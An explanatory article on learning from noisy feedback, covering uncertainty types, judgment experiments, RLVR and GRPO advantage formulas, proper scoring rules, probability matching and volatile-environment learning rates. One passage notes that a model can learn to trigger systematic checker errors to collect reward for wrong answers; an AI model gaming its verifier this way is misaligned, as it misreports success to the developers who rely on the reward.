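# Learning from Noisy Outcomes When Tasks Contain Irreducible Uncertainty

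## Irreducible uncertainty, kinds of feedback and reinforcement learning from checked answers

Learning from noisy outcomes means improving one's decisions when their results depend partly on chance. Doctors, recruiters, investors and weather forecasters face this problem, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1950s. More recently, it has arisen in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have these models attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed, but in some tasks a well-reasoned attempt can fail through bad luck.

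Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 60%. If a doctor tries each treatment on one patient, the better one will succeed and the worse one fail 28% of the time, the reverse will happen 18% of the time, and the two results will match the remaining 54% of the time. A single comparison therefore favors the worse treatment almost two times for every three that it favors the better one, however carefully the doctor reads the result.

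### Uncertainty that knowledge can and cannot remove

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare predicting a coin flip with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. Uncertainty about the word is called epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and a dictionary can remove it. Uncertainty about the coin is called aleatoric because it comes from randomness, and even the best model of the flip gives only a probability for each side.

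Irreducible uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains even for someone who knows everything the task allows them to know. It therefore depends on what information the task provides. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, a doctor who knows only a patient's age faces a spread of outcomes that a blood test might narrow. The whole spread is irreducible if the task provides only age, but if it also provides the blood test, the part that the test removes was due to the doctor's ignorance.

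In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on how data are collected as well as on the uncertainty itself. Young constructs a task in which every label in a practice region is a fair coin flip, while every label in a test region equals the same hidden bit, either 0 or 1. A single test example reveals the hidden bit, and therefore every test label, but no number of practice examples provides any information about it. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes the same drug to everyone learns more about that drug's success rate with each patient but nothing about the rival drug's.

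### Random outcomes and mistaken checks

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying a task and receiving a reward, which is a number that rates each attempt. A good attempt can receive a low reward because the outcome itself is random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to predict whether perturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular trait of cells. Biological experiments vary randomly, so the result can contradict a sound prediction even when the laboratory records that result correctly.

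A good attempt can also earn a low score when the correct answer is fixed but the checker makes a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive.

Only the randomness of outcomes is irreducible. A patient can take the right drug and still not recover, and better checking cannot change that. Checking errors can be corrected, because a better program, or a person with more time, can recheck an answer such as "0.5" and reach the right verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The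 worst configuration therefore rejected 46.2% of these correct answers and the best 4.8%, so switching from the worst to the best would remove about nine tenths of the false negatives on that set.

Checker errors and irreducible uncertainty can look alike to the learner. A correct answer that a faulty checker accepts 70% of the time and a treatment that works 70% of the time both produce a stream of ones and zeros with 70% ones. With the faulty checker, the learner should keep giving the same answer, because the rejections contain nothing useful about mathematics. But the treatment's 70% success rate is a fact about the world, and a good learner should become able to state it.

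Gupta and Joshi call a checker error random if its probability depends on whether the answer is correct, but not on the question or on anything else about the response. They call it systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors, but not random ones, and so collect reward for wrong answers.

### Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback

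Outcome feedback is information about what happened, given after each judgment or action. Psychologists have contrasted it with cognitive feedback, which describes how cues, judgments and outcomes are related. A cue is a piece of information that predicts the outcome imperfectly. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) follows a 1989 review in dividing cognitive feedback into three components. Task information describes the task, including how much each cue counts and how predictable the outcome is. Cognitive information describes the person's judgment policy, which is how they combine the cues. Functional validity information describes how well the person's judgments fit the task.

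*Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback* (Durbin, 1991) illustrates these categories with an experiment. Sixty participants rated job applicants from 1 to 9, trying to reproduce a committee's ratings. They had three scores for each applicant, which covered relevant experience, an ability test and an interview.

- Outcome feedback was the committee's rating of an applicant.
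- Task information was a bar chart of the weight that the committee gave to each of the three scores. (One score always had no weight at all.)
- Cognitive information included the same chart for the participant's own ratings, with weights that the software estimated by regression. Participants could also see what rating they would have given each applicant if they had followed their own rule exactly.

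Functional validity information, in this setting, would be something like the correlation between a participant's ratings and the committee's.

Outcome feedback gives the result of one case at a time, and each result depends partly on chance. Task information describes the pattern behind many cases, so chance in any one case hardly affects it. This is one reason to expect task information to be more useful when outcomes are noisy, and Balzer and colleagues found that it was the component that improved judgment.

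Some articles count task information as "cognitive feedback", while others do not. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of judgment studies, uses the term only for data about the judge's own policy and lists task information as a separate category. The statement "cognitive feedback improves judgment" can therefore be true in one article and false in another without any disagreement about the facts.

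Some feedback fits none of these categories. Haffke and Hübner (2015), in *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, showed people pairs of lotteries, with the prize and the chance of winning displayed for each. In half of the pairs the likelier lottery had the higher expected value (probability times prize), and in the other half the lottery with the larger prize did. Without feedback, participants mostly chose the likelier lottery and largely ignored the prizes. They did the same in a second experiment, which showed them the result of each gamble. In a third, participants learned after each choice whether it had been the better one by expected value, and they began to take account of both numbers. Haffke and Hübner call this error feedback, and they argue that outcome feedback failed because it is probabilistic and ambiguous. The evidence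 is suggestive rather than firm, because the comparison is across three separate experiments and the first had only 17 participants. Error feedback also requires somebody who already knows which choice is better, and outside the laboratory there is often no such person.

### Training a language model on checked answers

A language model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities that its parameters determine. Its policy is the resulting set of probabilities for every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes those probabilities using an automatic check. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

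1. The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A verifier, the program or model that does the checking, gives each response a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, typically the average reward of the group. What remains is the advantage: how much better a response scored than the average expected for its prompt.
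4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage become less so.

If the task is a mathematics problem and the verifier is correct, the reward amounts to error feedback, because it depends only on the answer. The same method gives outcome feedback when the task is to predict whether a patient will recover.

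The adjustment in step 4 is a policy gradient. For each response, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make that response more probable, and the training program moves them along it in proportion to the advantage:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log(probability of the response)

Any single adjustment may be poor because it rests on a handful of samples, but averaged over many samples, the adjustments point in the direction that increases expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec note that this also holds for random outcomes, provided that the advantage is the reward minus a baseline. In that case, randomness in the outcome makes each step less accurate but does not change the average direction.

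The baseline reduces how much the steps vary. If every response earned either 100 or 101 points, then without a baseline each sampled response would get a strong push upward, even the worse ones, and the preference for 101 would emerge only after many pushes had cancelled out. Subtracting the average leaves pushes of about +0.5 and −0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Intuitively, the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so equal pushes on all of them cancel out on average.

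Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used algorithm for this kind of training, adds a further operation. It divides by the spread of the rewards in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Several methods omit the division. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean and stops there. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean of the other responses in the group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a separate model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. For a group of eight responses of which three are correct, the group mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, and the advantages come out like this:

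| Method | Advantage | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (reward − group mean) / standard deviation | +1.291 | −0.775 |
| Dr. GRPO | reward − group mean | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | reward − mean of the other seven | +0.714 | −0.429 |

The Dr. GRPO and RLOO rows differ only by a constant factor of 8/7. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows this relationship in general form. A developer can absorb a constant factor into the size of the training step, but not the division in GRPO, because the divisor changes from group to group. With three correct responses out of eight, the division roughly doubles the advantages. With one out of eight, it triples them, raising the correct response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.646. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small spread can make gradients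 unstable. When all eight responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

### Scoring a stated probability

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one suits questions with a fixed answer but is too coarse for random outcomes. A model that must answer "recovers" or "does not recover" does best by always naming the more likely result, so its answer doesn't show how likely that result is. If the model instead gives a probability, which is scored once the outcome is known, the choice of score matters a great deal. Suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true chance of recovery is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.58 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70, so this reward favors claiming certainty even though the outcome is uncertain.

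A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. It is strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The example in commonest use is the log score. With *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) has it in this form:

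score = *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The last column below shows the average score for a patient whose true chance of recovery is 0.7.

| Stated probability | Score if the patient recovers | Score if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
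| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

A forecast of 0.7 scores about −0.61 on average, and a forecast of 0.99 scores about −1.39. Yet the 0.99 forecast scores better on seven patients out of ten. The honest forecast of 0.7 has the better average only because the 0.99 forecast is penalized heavily on the other three, so a learner who looks at a few cases may easily conclude that 0.99 is better. When the true chance is 0.7, no forecast can average better than about −0.61, and the gap between that score and zero is due to irreducible uncertainty.

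Another strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the same example, it averages 0.21 for a stated probability of 0.7 and 0.29 for 0.99. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the log score to a 1952 paper by Good. The Brier score has a finite worst value, but a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives a log score of minus infinity. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that marking a forecast right or wrong by whether it falls on the correct side of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because 0.51 and 0.99 get the same mark.

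Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of recovery, about 70% recover. Bereket and Leskovec measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins, comparing the average stated probability in each bin with the frequency of the event, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more predictions. If half of all patients recover, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose whom to treat. A strictly proper score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing patients with different chances of recovery.

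Developers can use the log score directly as the reward in RLVR, as Bereket and Leskovec did. The model generates several responses to a prompt, each ending in a probability, and all are scored against the same recorded outcome. The most overconfident responses therefore get the highest rewards in the group when the likely event happens and the lowest when it doesn't. Training favors honest probabilities only if the resulting updates toward and away from overconfidence keep their correct sizes over many prompts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts those sizes enough to make models overconfident.

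### One surprising outcome

The question of how a learner should respond to one surprising outcome applies both to people in judgment experiments and to language models in training. For example, a forecaster gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery, and the patient does not recover. The forecast may have been right, since it left a 30% chance of this outcome. The true chance may also have been lower than 70%, or may have fallen since the forecaster last checked. Or the clinic may have recorded the wrong result.

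How far a forecast should move after one outcome depends on how much data supports it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very uncertain about her best estimate of 20% because she has little data. If the chance of recovery from an illness is constant and the estimate is the proportion of past patients who recovered, then after 7 recoveries in 10 cases, one more failure lowers the estimate from 70% to 64%. After 70 recoveries in 100 cases, the same failure lowers it to 69.3%. Under those assumptions, a much larger revision would be chasing noise, which means changing one's judgments in response to variation that carries no information about what to do next.

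Durbin, summarizing work by the psychologists Doherty and Balzer, writes that a person whose answer turns out wrong will often abandon the rule behind it, even when the rule was correct. After repeated misses, the person may stop believing that any rule exists and start to guess. In training, the size of a language model's adjustment depends on choices developers made beforehand: the step size, the baseline, and whether to divide by the spread of the group's rewards. Plain GRPO has no term for how predictable the task is, so an answer that fails through bad luck gets the same low reward as one that fails through bad reasoning.

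## Guessing a biased random sequence

The simplest setting in which people chase noise is a guessing game. On each round, the player predicts whether a green or a red light will come on. Green comes on at random 70% of the time, regardless of earlier rounds. The player gets outcome feedback after every guess by seeing which light comes on.

The best policy is to guess green on every round, which psychologists call maximizing. It is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green on about 70% of rounds and red on about 30%, which psychologists call probability matching. If their guesses are independent of the lights, they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Matching does worse because each red guess has a 30% chance of being right, while a green guess would have had a 70% chance.

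Repeating the last outcome is also right 58% of the time, because it succeeds whenever two successive lights agree. This strategy is known as win-stay, lose-shift, since the player keeps a guess that was right and changes one that was wrong. It also produces 70% green guesses, because it copies the lights one round late. Researchers can therefore tell whether someone is matching at random or reacting to each result by looking at when they switch, but not by counting their green guesses.

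| Strategy | Green guesses | Correct | Switches after a correct guess | Switches after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Green on a random 70% of rounds | 70% | 58% | 36% | 50% |
| Repeat the last outcome | 70% | 58% | 0% | 100% |

### How common matching is

*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) traces the first reports of matching to experiments in the early 1950s, in which players had to learn the odds from the lights. But people also match when they know the odds from the start. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of students to guess the colors of five cards from a deck in which green was the most common color. Only 42% of one class and 38% of the other guessed green five times, and about 30% of the students spread their guesses roughly in proportion to the colors in the deck.

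A much larger sample gives similar figures. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans using two versions of the problem. In one, people predicted the top card after each of ten shuffles of a deck with seven 1s and three 2s, at an imaginary $100 per correct guess, and 36% chose 1 every time. In the other, they predicted six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green, and 30% always chose red. The remaining participants guessed the rarer result at least once, but not all of them guessed it in proportion to its probability.

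People's choices also depend on the goal of the game. In *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025), participants searched for a character in one of two rooms. Most matched and a few maximized. When the goal was to hide from the character, they tended to reverse the proportions, choosing the likelier room less often.

### Money, feedback and long practice

People who make ten guesses about an imaginary deck have little reason to find the best policy and no chance to learn it. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, ran three experiments that combined substantial payments, regular feedback and long training. According to Koehler and James, participants earned money for each correct prediction and, after every 50 rounds, saw their own success rate beside the rate an optimal strategy could have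 achieved.

Koehler and James give the results of two of the experiments, counting as maximizers those who chose the likelier outcome at least 50 times in a row. Six of 16 participants did so in the first experiment, which had 300 rounds, and 8 of 12 did in the second, which had 1,800. Someone guessing green on a random 70% of rounds would almost never produce such a run, so the criterion distinguishes maximizers from people who guess this way. The difference between the experiments is weaker evidence that practice increases maximizing. If practice had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in four, and a longer experiment also gives each person more chances to produce a run of 50.

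Shanks and colleagues concluded that their results supported rational choice theory, and that money, feedback and training had all contributed. Koehler and James drew nearly the opposite lesson. They were struck that a third of the participants in the longer experiment never settled on such a simple policy, despite playing hundreds of rounds and being told repeatedly that they could do better. Both readings fit the data. Outcome feedback can lead people to the best policy in this task, but it takes a very long time and does not work for everyone.

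Feedback has some effect even when it contains no new information. Koehler and James describe a 2007 experiment in which Newell and Rakow told participants the full odds before the first guess. Participants who then saw the outcomes moved further toward maximizing than those who did not. One possible reason is reinforcement, in which people gradually guess the more likely event more often because that guess wins more often.

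### Switching after a loss

If people simply repeated the last outcome, that alone would explain why their choices match the outcome frequencies. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, provide data that can test this explanation. Each of their 110 participants made 100 choices between two options in one of four tasks and saw after every choice what both options had paid.

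One of the tasks closely resembles the guessing game. On each round, with equal probability, either option A paid 6 points and B nothing, or B paid 9 and A nothing. Choosing B every time earns 4.5 points a round on average, while choosing whichever option paid last earns 3.75. People chose B 70–73% of the time after B had paid and 50–63% of the time after A had paid, so the last result influenced them weakly, even though it carried no information. They chose the option that had just paid 58% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the last result and 100% if they had always followed it.

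Another task offered a safe zero or a gamble that usually gained 1 point and occasionally lost 10. Of the people who gambled and lost, only 33% then switched to the safe option, compared with 22% of those who gambled and won. People were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss. A rule based only on the last round cannot produce this delay, which suggests that people were responding to the sequence as a whole.

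### Searching for patterns

Players may guess red because they think they have found a pattern that predicts it. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, treat matching as a by-product of searching for patterns. A player who keeps trying out false patterns will guess each color about as often as it appears, as someone who had found a real pattern would, but will make many more mistakes.

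In the first half of their experiment, Gaissmaier and Schooler had participants guess a random sequence and classed each participant as a matcher or a maximizer based on those guesses. The second half followed without a break, but its sequence contained a pattern. The matchers were significantly more likely to find and exploit it.

This is the best evidence for the view that matching is sensible when a sequence might not be random. Always guessing green is right at most 70% of the time, whereas a player who discovers a fixed pattern can be right on every round. She also doesn't need to be very confident in a pattern before acting on it. If she has confidence *c* in a rule that predicts red on the next round, and otherwise believes that the lights are random, her probability of red is *c* + 0.3(1 − *c*), which exceeds one half when *c* is above about 29%.

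Beliefs about the source of the outcomes seem to matter. *Measuring the influence of prior beliefs on probabilistic estimations* (Filipowicz, Valadao and colleagues, 2014) summarizes a 2010 experiment by Green and colleagues in which participants who believed they controlled the task were much more likely to maximize than those who were unsure how it produced its outcomes. Koehler and James cite a 1960 experiment by Morse and Runquist in which emphasizing that the sequence was random led to more maximizing.

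This defense has two problems. First, one wrong prediction refutes a rule without exceptions, so after a few hundred rounds of failed rules, a player should give the next one a probability well below 29%. Second, as Koehler and James note, a player can look for patterns while guessing green every time. The light shows the outcome whichever color the player guessed, so guessing red, unlike a doctor's trial of a second drug, gives no extra information.

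The evidence that searching causes matching is also mixed. When Wolford and colleagues gave players a second mental task in 2004, the players matched less, as expected if the task interrupted a search. Otto and colleagues found no such difference in 2011. Even a reliable effect would have another explanation, because matching requires players to keep track of how often they have guessed each color and maximizing does not.

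### Expecting causes to work every time

People may keep looking for patterns because they expect causes to be reliable. If green usually comes on but sometimes doesn't, someone with this expectation will suppose that something hidden causes the exceptions. Dinh and Danks (2022), in *Expectations of Causal Determinism in Causal Learning*, cite earlier work in which even four-year-olds resisted the idea that a cause could work only some of the time.

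Dinh and Danks tested how such expectations affect learning. In one of their experiments, 81 adults watched series of 12 short animations and rated how strongly one event caused another, on a scale from −100 to 100. Some series showed a moving ball hitting a stationary one, which people expect to work almost every time. Others showed a ball flickering between two colors before it moved, which people find a much less convincing cause. When a series included failures, the pattern was the same for both causes, with nine successes in twelve trials and the first failure on the fifth. After that failure, ratings of the collision were 58 points lower than at the start, while ratings of the flicker were only about 18 points lower.

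A sharp reaction to one failure can be reasonable. An earlier report, *Effects of Causal Determinism on Causal Learning Trajectories*, explains the reaction by proposing that learners weigh two hypotheses, that the cause always works and that it works only sometimes. For example, suppose a learner starts out 90% sure that the cause always works, and considers every success rate equally likely if it doesn't. After four successes, she expects the next attempt to succeed with 99.6% probability. One failure rules out "always", and her estimate drops to 71%. A learner who never considered "always" would drop only from 83% to 71%. The first learner's estimate falls further because she had a stronger expectation of success before the failure.

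These experiments measured opinions about causes, so they are only indirectly relevant to guessing lights. Koehler and James report more direct evidence from a 2003 study by West and Stanovich. Matchers were more likely than maximizers to believe that a long run of one outcome raises the chance of the other. Someone who believes this about independent random events will see a reason to guess red after a run of greens.

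### Matching when there is no pattern to find

In 2009, Koehler and James ran an experiment that removed the opportunity to search for patterns. Participants knew that a bag held 30 green marbles and 10 red ones. Some watched 40 random draws one at a time, while others learned only the totals. They then bet on 20 further draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Some guessed draw by draw without feedback, and others stated only how many times they would guess each color. Participants matched to the same high degree in every condition, including the one in which they neither saw a sequence nor produced one. Searching for patterns is therefore not necessary for matching, although it may still contribute when people watch a sequence unfold.

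Koehler and James propose that people base their guesses on the overall outcome they expect. When most people hear that a die with seven green sides and three red ones will be rolled ten times, they immediately think of seven greens and three reds, and they guess each color that many times. In *Banking on a Bad Bet*, James and Koehler tested this by making it harder to think of the rounds as one sequence. Some participants bet on the same game ten times. Others bet on ten different games, such as a wheel of fortune and a draw of ping-pong balls, each with the same 70% and 30% odds. Strict matching was used by 38% of participants who played the same game and 3% of those who played different games, while strict maximizing was used by 44% and 70%, respectively.

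Many matchers also recognize the better policy when shown it. In another experiment by Koehler and James, participants guessed which of two cups hid a coin in each of ten pairs, and then compared a player who had matched with one who had maximized. More than 40% of those who had matched said that the maximizer should expect to earn more. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they matched deliberately because the sequence might not be random. They seem instead to have given the first answer that came to mind.

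### Language models as players

Toubia and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini each participant's answers to other survey questions and asked it to answer the same questions as that person would. On the card and dice problems, these simulated participants always maximized. Zhang and Ma (2026) used the same survey with six other models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and got the same result. The maximizing rate among the human participants was 30%.

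The models gave the better answer but failed to imitate the people, and they may not have chosen it by comparing payoffs. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models that had to give one of two answers with a stated probability almost always gave the likelier one. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and none could reliably choose at the stated odds without a random-number tool. A model that picks the likelier option even when told to match the stated odds may pick it in a betting game for the same reason.

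The card and dice problems state the odds and give no feedback. To test learning from outcomes, Horowitz and Plonsky ran their four tasks on two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the task that paid either 6 or 9 points, the models reacted to noise more consistently than people did. The win-stay, lose-shift rule matched 59% of people's choices and 87–100% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how it received its history.

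*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found the opposite behavior in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5. The models chose between two planets for 100 rounds, with a 75% chance of gold on one and 25% on the other, and saw only the result for the planet they had chosen. With the least random output setting, they chose the better planet 95–98% of the time and switched after at most about 10% of losses. This is not clear evidence of maximizing, because the better planet was always X, which the models tended to choose first anyway. When both planets had a 25% chance of gold, the models still chose the same one at least 80% of the time in 90% or more of the runs, so their persistence did not depend on having found a better option.

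## Tracking a quantity that is noisy and may also change

In the guessing game the odds stayed fixed, so a player who knew them had no reason to react to the latest light. In many other tasks the odds can change. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a drive to work that takes longer than usual. If a truck broke down, the driver should take the same route tomorrow, but if road works have begun, she should consider another. Often she doesn't know which caused the delay.

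Stochasticity, or noise, is the scatter of outcomes around the current true value. Volatility is change in the true value itself. Either can produce a surprising outcome. A learner should update its estimate if the true value has changed, because the old estimate is outdated, but not if the surprise was only noise.

### A rule for updating an estimate

Most research on this problem starts from one simple rule:

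new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error the learner adds to her estimate. If the driver expects 40 minutes and the trip takes 60, a learning rate of 0.5 raises her estimate to 50 minutes and a rate of 0.1 raises it to 42.

An ordinary average follows the same rule, with a learning rate that shrinks as data accumulate. When an eleventh patient lowered the estimated chance of recovery from 70% to 64%, the learning rate was 1/11. This works well for a quantity that never changes, because the error of the average keeps falling toward zero.

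With a constant learning rate, the estimate never settles. Call the rate *a*, the noise variance *s*, and the variance of the estimate's error *V*. Each update keeps a share 1 − *a* of the old error and adds a share *a* of the new noise. The two are independent, so their variances add:

new *V* = (1 − *a*)² *V* + *a*² *s*

After many updates *V* stops changing, and solving for it gives

*V* = *s* × *a* / (2 − *a*)

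If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a learning rate of 0.5 leaves a typical error of about 5.8 minutes, however many trips the driver makes. A rate of 0.1 leaves about 2.3 minutes. But the lower rate is slow to catch up when the true value does change. After a sudden change, a rate of 0.5 closes at least 90% of the gap in 4 trips, while a rate of 0.1 takes 22. (Developers who train a language model on noisy rewards face a similar trade-off when they choose the size of the training step.)

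### The best rate for a drifting quantity

The best compromise depends on how fast the quantity changes and how noisy the outcomes are. Suppose the true value takes a random step with variance *v* before each outcome, and the noise around it has variance *s*. If the steps and the noise are normally distributed and the learner knows *v* and *s*, the best method is the Kalman filter, which tracks *w*, the variance of the error in the current estimate. Piray and Daw (2021) use this filter as their starting point in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*.

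1. Before each outcome, the uncertainty grows from *w* to *w* + *v*, because the true value may have moved.
2. The learning rate is (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*), which is the uncertain part of the estimate as a share of everything that could have caused the surprise.
3. After the outcome, the uncertainty shrinks to (1 − learning rate) × (*w* + *v*).

Over many rounds the learning rate settles at a constant value *K*. At that point *w* equals *K* × *s*, and substituting this into step 3 gives

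*K*² / (1 − *K*) = *v* / *s*

The best long-run learning rate therefore depends only on the ratio of the drift variance to the noise variance. The table shows three cases in which the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| Standard deviation of daily drift | *v* / *s* | Best learning rate | Typical error after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.01 | 0.095 | 3.1 minutes |
| 3.2 minutes | 0.1 | 0.27 | 5.2 minutes |
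| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.62 | 7.9 minutes |

If the noise in the last row doubled to 20 minutes, the best rate would fall from 0.62 to 0.39.

Setting the rate too low adds more error than setting it too high. A driver who uses 0.62 when the drift is 1 minute a day has a typical error of 6.7 minutes instead of 3.1. One who uses 0.095 when the drift is 10 minutes a day has a typical error of 21 minutes instead of 7.9. With these numbers, a driver who can't tell which drift she faces has good reason to err toward the higher rate.

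### Telling noise from change

The learner needs to know both variances to use the formula, but she usually has to estimate them from the outcomes. This is difficult because more volatility and more stochasticity both make outcomes vary more. She can tell the two apart only by the order of the outcomes. If noise made one trip unusually long, the next tends to be shorter, whereas after a real change the next tends to be long too.

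On two hypothetical routes, the travel time changes from one day to the next with a standard deviation of about 14 minutes. On one route, the true value is constant and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. On the other, there is no noise, and the true value drifts randomly by about 14 minutes a day. Successive changes have a correlation of −0.5 on the noisy route, because an increase tends to be followed by a decrease, and zero on the drifting route. The best learning rate is eventually close to 0 for the noisy route and exactly 1 for the drifting one. But a correlation estimated from ten changes has a standard error of about 0.3, so a couple of weeks of driving provides only weak evidence about which route is which.

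Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both variances at once. It holds many candidate pairs of values, runs the Kalman filter with each, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the outcomes better. In simulations, its learning rate correctly rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity.

They then disabled one part of the model at a time. Without the part that estimates stochasticity, the model could explain scatter in the outcomes only as volatility. When noise increased, it inferred that the true value was moving faster and raised its learning rate, when it should have lowered it. With the volatility estimate disabled instead, the model treated real changes as noise and learned more slowly when it needed to learn faster. A learner who mistakes noise for change should therefore learn faster, rather than more slowly, when noise increases, and experimenters can look for that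 reversal.

### People learn faster when the odds change

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known test of volatility. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which paid on each trial. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue paid 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

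Behrens and colleagues estimated each person's learning rate by fitting the update rule to their choices in the later part of each phase. The rates were higher in the volatile phase and, on average, close to those of a program that made the best statistical use of the same outcomes. People evidently noticed how changeable the odds were, although nobody told them when the phases changed.

The size of this effect may depend on the analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) fitted models whose learning rate can vary from trial to trial, and found no difference in learning rate between the stable and volatile phases of the same design. One possible reason is that the phases differed in length. However, many other experiments, including the much larger one described below, have found the increase.

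The Behrens task could not test the response to noise separately because each outcome was either a win or a loss. As Piray and Daw point out, how much such outcomes vary depends only on the odds of winning. To change the noise independently, an experimenter needs outcomes that can take many values.

### People learn more slowly when they know about the noise

In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans* (Diederen and Schultz, 2015), 31 people predicted rewards between 0 and 100 points. The rewards came from six distributions, each with a mean of 35 or 65 and a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 15. The means never changed, so once a person had learned them, noise was the only source of variation. Before each prediction, a short, medium or tall bar showed how variable the next reward would be.

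Participants reduced their learning rates as they gained experience, and they reacted less to an error of a given size when rewards were more variable. Those who adjusted in this way predicted the means more accurately, but those who scaled down their errors too strongly learned too little from them. For example, dividing an error of 15 points by a standard deviation of 15 leaves a correction of at most one point.

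Piray and Daw describe experiments, published by Nassar and colleagues in 2010 and 2012, in which participants predicted numbers that scattered around a true value. This value occasionally jumped, and the amount of scatter differed between blocks of trials. Participants' learning rates were lower in the noisier blocks, but they rose after a jump and were higher for larger errors.

When changes are sudden, it is sensible to treat a large error as evidence of a change. Suppose that the true value has a 10% chance of jumping before each outcome, and that after a jump it may land anywhere in a range of 300 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the learner's estimate was accurate, the probability that the value has jumped is only about 6% after an error of 20 points, but 97% after an error of 40 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the probability after a 40-point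 error is only 12%. A learner who underestimates the noise will therefore mistake some of it for jumps.

People may not need to do these calculations exactly. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) studied 30 people in a version of this task with a 10% chance of a jump. A model that ran a few simple update rules side by side, each with its own learning rate, could match their performance.

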